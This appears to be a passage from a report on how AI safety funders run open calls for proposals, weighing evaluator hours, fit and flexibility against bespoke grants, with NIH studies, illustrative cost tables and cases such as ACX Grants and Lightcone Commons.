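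These findings conflict less than they first appear to. As in the dispute over reviewers' agreement, Fang and colleagues looked only at the top of the range, where there is less difference to detect. Scores can help separate strong proposals from mediocre ones even if they are little help in predicting which strong proposal will do best. The top of the range is still worth studying, because an agency with a low success rate makes its hardest choices there.

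Both analyses covered only funded grants, so neither could show whether the NIH had rejected better projects. They also measured productivity by papers and citations, which are a doubtful measure of success in AI safety. A widely cited benchmark might do little to reduce risk, while a report that leads a government to change its rules might have few citations. The main lesson for a private funder is to be wary of small score differences near its funding bar. The studies don't show whether an AI safety grantmaker can recognize the few projects that will matter most.

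### Paying researchers to change topic

A call for proposals is also meant to influence what people work on. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much money this takes by studying the NIH's targeted calls, which ask for research on a particular disease, method or group of patients. Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money it offered, then looked at who applied.

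Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money it takes to get scientists to change direction. If, to use invented numbers, scientists were as likely to apply to a $1 million call close to their own work as to a $3 million call slightly further away, the extra $2 million would make up for the distance. Myers also had to allow for differences between fields and years. According to the online appendix, part of the analysis groups applications by the institute that would fund them, the review group that judged them and the year.

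Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount of money. According to the American Economic Association's summary, a call's similarity to a scientist's existing work influenced the decision to apply much more than the money available did. Scientists who change topic may have to learn new methods, find new collaborators and lose some of the advantage of their earlier work, and a larger grant makes up for only part of that.

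Myers also found that targeted calls may be worth their extra cost, because the scientists who pursued them tended to be more productive. This gives an AI safety funder a reason to try to attract established researchers from other fields, even if persuading each one is expensive. But the funder should expect most applications to come from people whose work is already close to the topics on its list, and a larger budget alone probably won't change that.

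It may be cheaper for funders to relate AI safety topics to work researchers already do. The Alignment Project sorted its questions by academic discipline, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call did something similar for researchers who already studied jailbreaks. Both approaches should attract more people than a general appeal to work on AI safety, though neither funder has published figures that would test this.

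Myers's estimates may not fit AI safety closely. NIH scientists often have laboratories and long careers in one area, whereas a young machine learning researcher may be able to switch topics in a few months. NIH applicants could also seek funding for their own ideas, so a targeted call had to compete with work they already wanted to do. Someone with no other source of funding might change direction for less money, but might also change back when the grant ends. Myers's results cover who pursues a grant and how productive the research is, so an AI safety funder can't use them to predict how many people will stay in the field.

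The NIH now publishes far fewer targeted calls. In *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years*, a former official who posts as formernih (2026) counts 120 funding announcements in 2025, down 84%, and only 14 in 2026 by mid-March. The official blames a change of policy. Because of the decline, researchers will have fewer new calls for updating Myers's estimates.

### When applications cost almost nothing

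Most of these studies predate AI tools that can write proposals. In 2025 the NIH announced a limit on the number of applications it considers from each lead researcher. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that some researchers had used AI tools to submit more than 40 different applications. According to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*, the limit took effect on September 25, 2025, and allows six applications per calendar year, including renewals and resubmissions. Training grants are among the exceptions.

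The NIH acknowledged that relatively few researchers submitted more than six applications a year, so its limit of six should not affect most people. But a few people who submit many applications can create a lot of work. If 25 people each sent 40 applications, and each application took 15 minutes to screen, staff would need 250 hours to screen them all. With a limit of six per person, they would need 37.5 hours.

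However, a limit on applications per person doesn't stop more people from sending one each. The NIH does not appear to have published 2026 figures showing whether total applications have risen or fallen since the change. The former official's count covers calls rather than applications, so it doesn't answer the question either.

AI also weakens the contest model's assumption that a strong proposal takes less time to write when the idea is good. If a language model can write an equally polished proposal for any idea in a few minutes, funders can infer very little about the idea from the quality of the writing. Applicants save time, but staff have more to read and less evidence to judge it by. The problem is worse with short forms, because 300 convincing words are easy to generate and leave little room for the details that would reveal a weak plan.

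A private funder can respond more freely than a public agency. It can limit each person to two or three expressions of interest. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call let applicants submit as many as they liked, and adding a limit would have been simple. A private funder can also give more weight to past work and a short conversation, which are harder to fake. But past work favors people with an established record, and conversations take up the staff time that the short form was meant to save.

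## Comparing the cases on evaluator effort, fit and flexibility

A simple formula gives the total staff and reviewer hours that a call takes:

*H* = *F* + *N*·*s* + *n*·*r*

Here *F* is the hours needed to write and run the call, *N* the number of applications, *s* the hours to screen one, *n* the number of full proposals, and *r* the hours to investigate one. Dividing *H* by the number of awards gives effort per grant, and dividing it by the money awarded gives effort per dollar. The formula leaves out payment and follow-up, which take about the same time however a proposal arrived.

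### A worked example

Nobody appears to have published all of these numbers for a real AI safety call, so the ones below are invented.

| Part of the work | Calculation | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running the call | *F* | 600 | 23% |
| Screening applications | 800 × 0.25 | 200 | 8% |
| Investigating full proposals | 150 × 12 | 1,800 | 69% |
| Total | | 2,600 | 100% |

If 60 awards averaging $0.5 million result, the call takes about 43 hours per award, or 87 hours per million dollars. Suppose a grantmaker spends 300 hours on one bespoke grant of $20 million. That is seven times as long as the call takes per award, but only 15 hours per million dollars, so the call takes almost six times as much effort per dollar. To match the bespoke grant's effort per dollar, the call's awards would have to average about $2.9 million.

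Grants of $20 million are no longer unusual for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Most of its AI and biosecurity grants above that size date from 2026. But a grant that large is not an alternative for a researcher who needs $500,000, so we should compare the call with a bespoke $500,000 grant.

Someone has to investigate each proposal whether or not it came from an open call, so the comparison depends on how long it took to get the proposal. In the example, writing the call and screening the applications took 800 hours and produced 150 proposals worth investigating, or about five hours each. A grantmaker who can find equally good proposals faster through reading and conversations doesn't need a call. This is probably easy among people the grantmaker already knows and much harder in an unfamiliar discipline.

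### Which numbers matter most

Each row of the next table changes one thing in the example, except the last, which doubles the size of the call but keeps the hours spent writing and running it the same.

| Change | Total hours | Hours per award | Hours per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 43 | 87 |
| 1,600 applications instead of 800 | 2,800 | 47 | 93 |
| 300 full proposals instead of 150 | 4,400 | 73 | 147 |
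| 75 full proposals instead of 150 | 1,700 | 28 | 57 |
| Average award of $1 million | 2,600 | 43 | 43 |
| Average award of $50,000 | 2,600 | 43 | 867 |
| Twice as many applications, full proposals and awards | 4,600 | 38 | 77 |

Doubling the number of applications adds only 8% to the work if staff can dismiss each extra one in 15 minutes, while doubling the number of full proposals adds 69%. A large influx of AI-written applications is therefore most harmful when the weak ones are convincing enough to reach the second stage.

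Award size has the largest effect on effort per dollar but doesn't change effort per grant. Making the call bigger saves effort only by spreading the 600 hours of writing and running it over more awards. Each award still needs about 33 hours of screening and investigation, including work on proposals that fail.

The 12 hours allowed for an investigation are also uncertain. Several years ago, a manager of a small-grants fund guessed that an application from a stranger needs at least five more hours of interviews and reference checks, and often ten. The manager expected the average grant made without that work to do more harm than good. Grants to new organizations surely take longer.

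The Alignment Project published more of these numbers than any other AI safety call. It received about 800 applications and 101 full proposals, and made 60 awards totaling about $36 million. With the invented values for everything else, evaluation would have taken about 2,000 hours, or 34 hours per award and 56 per million dollars. But the project's experts spent weeks helping each shortlisted team. If that help and the later review took 30 hours per proposal, the figures would rise to 64 hours per award and 106 per million dollars.

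These figures leave out any later grants to the same grantees. Coefficient Giving expects its heavy early work on new grantees to lead to more capacity and impact later, and work on strangers found through a call may do the same. Suppose six of the 60 grantees in the example later receive renewals of $10 million each, and each renewal takes 50 hours. The call and the renewals together then move $90 million in 2,900 hours, or 32 hours per million dollars. That is still twice the figure for the bespoke grant, but much closer to it than the figure for the call alone. A funder would therefore need to track its grantees for several years to know whether its calls are efficient.

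### Three investigators and $157 million

Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants totaling $157 million in 2025, and had three grant investigators late in the year. That is about $52 million and 67 grants per investigator. If each investigator had spent a full 1,800-hour year only on grantmaking, they would have had about 27 hours per grant, including time spent on proposals they rejected.

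This does not measure how efficient the team's 2025 call was, because the total includes bespoke grants and the calculation leaves out support staff. The number of investigators also changed during the year. If it averaged two, each would have handled about $79 million and 100 grants.

The figure is at least plausible. Muehlhauser told applicants in 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. But those are also dollars per grantmaker, and the result changes completely if we count everyone who works on grants. A summer 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin gives these estimates for 2025 grants and for staff working on AI safety:

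| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Staff | Dollars per person | Grants per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | 70 | $5.7 million | 3 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | 8 | $4.4 million | 11 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | 2 | $5 million | 14 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | 1 | $6 million | 234 |

The four funders grant similar amounts of money per staff member, but the number of grants per staff member differs by a factor of more than 70. Much of that difference comes from people who aren't counted in the staff column. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, and Manifund lets outside regrantors make their own decisions.

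The staff counts are rough as well. Manifund's November edition listed only 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, which would raise its figure from $5.7 million to $9.3 million per person. Staff numbers from 2026 are also a poor match for grants from 2025, when the funder was smaller.

Oliver Habryka launched a platform in 2026 so that donors could share applications and evaluators. In his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, he said each evaluator should expect to spend at least 40–50 hours getting started and another 20–30 hours on each quarterly round. He expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round. If a dozen evaluators each spent 70 hours on a $20 million round, they would spend 42 hours per million dollars. In later rounds of the same size, at 25 hours each, that would fall to 15 hours per million, the same as for the large bespoke grant in the example.

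The number of evaluators is invented, and Habryka calls his figure for hours a lower bound. The calculation also leaves out the platform's own screening team and the time donors spend deciding whom to trust. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a donor who doesn't already know any of the evaluators, and 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly.

Lightcone Commons also pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors direct through them and takes another 3% for itself, with lower rates for the largest donors. A $2 million grant to a well-known group would earn an evaluator $40,000, while a $50,000 grant to a stranger would earn $1,000, or $100 an hour if checking the stranger takes ten hours. An evaluator who cared only about money would therefore favor large, familiar organizations, as would a funder who measured effort per dollar.

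### ACX Grants, a small call open to almost anything

ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs through his blog, combines small awards with a short application. It funds charitable and scientific projects in many fields, including AI safety. According to *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), the form takes 15–30 minutes, and an evaluator with questions might need a similar amount of the applicant's time. Alexander planned to give away about $1 million, mostly in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

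He received 654 applications and funded 42 of them (6.4%), as he reports in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The 39 awards he listed total about $1.65 million, with a median of $45,000. At 15 minutes per application, screening would have taken about 164 hours. That is about four hours per award, but about 100 hours per million dollars of listed awards, which is more than the invented call needs for all its evaluation work.

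Alexander told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that many had great ideas. He had turned some down because his team couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable, and others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. Spending ten hours on every application would have taken 6,540 hours, more than three and a half working years. Even ten hours on a single $45,000 grant works out to 222 hours per million dollars. Passing over proposals that are hard to judge is sensible for a small program, but it probably loses some of the most original ones.

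Volunteers in nine categories, from biology to forecasting, looked over the shortlisted proposals. About 100 more people offered to help, but no grant clearly matched their expertise. The AI evaluators included Habryka and Mendel, so this small call drew on some of the same people as the large funders. Two other evaluators won grants, and Alexander brought in an outside funder to deal with the conflict of interest.

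An earlier round shows why expertise matters even for quick judgments. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Alexander describes sorting 656 applications with help from several groups of specialists. His five biology reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.55 with each other, while his own guesses correlated at only 0.15 with theirs. A funder could save its experts' time by having generalists screen applications first, but in a technical field the generalists might discard the wrong ones.

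That round also shows that a call can let the funder change grant amounts. Many people asked for $50,000–100,000, whatever their projects needed, because Alexander had named that as the maximum. After making his other choices, he dropped the five or six least promising grants and gave the money to the project that most evaluators thought was best.

### The cases side by side

The last two columns of this table are judgments based on each program's rules and results. "Unknown" means no published figure or clear evidence was found.

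| Case | Who evaluates | First form | Success rate | Typical award | Room to reshape a project | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning call, 2021 | Funder's staff | Unknown | Unknown | Up to $1 million | Unknown | Moderate, four broad areas |
| Agent benchmark call, 2023 | Funder's staff | Unknown | Unknown | $300,000–3 million | Some, mainly in timing | Close, one topic |
| Technical safety call, 2025 | Funder's staff | 300 words | Unknown | $50,000–5 million | Good, some applicants could revise | Close, with favored topics |
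| AI governance call, 2024–26 | Staff, sometimes with advisers | About 1 hour | Unknown | $200,000–2 million a year | Good once an investigation began | Mixed, important gaps remained |
| Forecasting call, closed 2026 | Funder's staff | 300 words, up to 4 hours | Unknown | $100,000–1 million | Unknown | Poor after the funder's priorities changed |
| Alignment Project, first round | AISI staff and expert reviewers | 1,200 words | 7.5% | £50,000–1 million | Good before the award, limited after | Broad, strong on theory |
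| OpenAI fast grants | OpenAI | Short, length unknown | Unknown | $100,000–2 million | Unknown | Close to OpenAI's own research |
| Anthropic fellowship | Anthropic and Constellation | Application and tests | About 1.6% | About $127,000 | High, with a mentor | Very close to Anthropic's research |
| ACX Grants 2025 | Organizer and volunteer experts | 15–30 minutes | 6.4% | Median $45,000 | Unknown | Broad, no fixed topics |
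| Bespoke grants to known groups | Grantmakers | Usually none | Unknown | Up to tens of millions of dollars | High | Usually close |
| Funder-originated grants | Grantmakers and recruiters | None | Unknown | Varies widely | High | Very close at the start |

The three published success rates are below 8%, but they come from programs with a fixed budget or a limited number of places. The 2025 technical call had a more flexible budget, so its rate could have been much higher.

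While his team's governance call was still open, Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Even if a funder picks the best proposals from a call and each grant matches the published topics, the portfolio as a whole can miss the work the funder most wants.

Calls differ from bespoke grants more in fit than in flexibility. Open Philanthropy told governance applicants that they could clarify and develop their proposals with the investigator before settling the budget. After that point, the process was much like the one for a bespoke grant. Calls lose flexibility mainly at an earlier stage, when someone whose best idea doesn't suit the form or the list either changes it to fit or never applies.

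### Design choices that ease the trade-off

The best first-stage form is the shortest one that still lets a specialist reject an application with confidence. A short form saves time for both applicants and evaluators. If it takes 15 minutes to screen and a longer one takes 30, the short form would save evaluators 200 hours across 800 applications. But if it gives staff too little information and they invite 17 more weak applicants to send full proposals, investigating those proposals at 12 hours each would take 204 hours and cancel the saving.

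Delegating approval saves little evaluator time. If a second approver spends two hours on each of the 60 awards in the example, removing that step saves 120 hours, or less than 5% of the total. But it frees time for the busiest senior people, and applicants no longer have to wait for them. The drawback is that nobody with different knowledge sees the proposal. In Alexander's earlier round, the biology reviewers had approved the science of one project, but a friend who invests in startups found it odd that the applicants were asking for more money, since their former backer usually funded its teams well. The friend also noticed that an impressive executive had disappeared from their recent reports. A second approver from another field may be worth two hours on a large or risky grant, even if a second biologist isn't.

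"Revise and resubmit" mainly improves fit. Suppose staff ask 80 applicants to try again and spend an hour on each, including their comments and the second reading. If 20 of the new versions go on to a 12-hour investigation and eight win grants, the extra work comes to 320 hours, or 40 per award, which is almost the same as the average for the whole call. That time is well spent if the eight projects fit the call better than the next eight in the pile, but not if staff already have more good proposals than they can investigate, because the resubmissions then only lengthen the queue.

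Accepting ideas outside the published list adds little work at the first stage. If 80 of the 800 applications are off the list, and each takes an hour to screen instead of 15 minutes, the funder spends an extra 60 hours. Giving priority to the listed areas, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025, should reduce the number of off-list applications. Finding someone qualified to investigate the good ones is harder. ACX Grants had no list of topics, and it needed volunteers from nine categories to award less than $2 million. A funder with a small staff could accept off-list ideas only when it can name a person able to judge them, and pass the rest to other donors. Lightcone Commons already imports applications from several other programs, so applicants to those programs don't have to start again.

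Narrow topics make each proposal easier to judge, but the hours spent writing the call are spread over fewer awards. Suppose a call on one subject takes 300 hours to write and run, and attracts 200 applications, leading to 40 full proposals and 16 grants. With the same screening and investigation times as before, the total is 830 hours, or 52 per award, compared with 43 for the broader call. The hours per award would match only if specialization cut each investigation from 12 hours to a little under nine. That seems achievable for a subject with clear standards, such as benchmarks. However, a narrow call risks making the portfolio lopsided, as happened after the benchmark call.

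A funder can also make judgments faster by publishing a scoring rubric. One critic, who spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, argues that most AI safety funders judge governance proposals too informally. The homelessness programs scored each result on a fixed scale, such as up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance. A similar rubric would let junior staff do more of the screening and show applicants what counts. But nobody can yet say how many points a new theory of alignment deserves, and AI governance projects have few results that a funder can count within a year or two. The critic accepts that grantmakers should sometimes override the score, provided they write down why. That would keep some flexibility, though every exception would take senior staff time.
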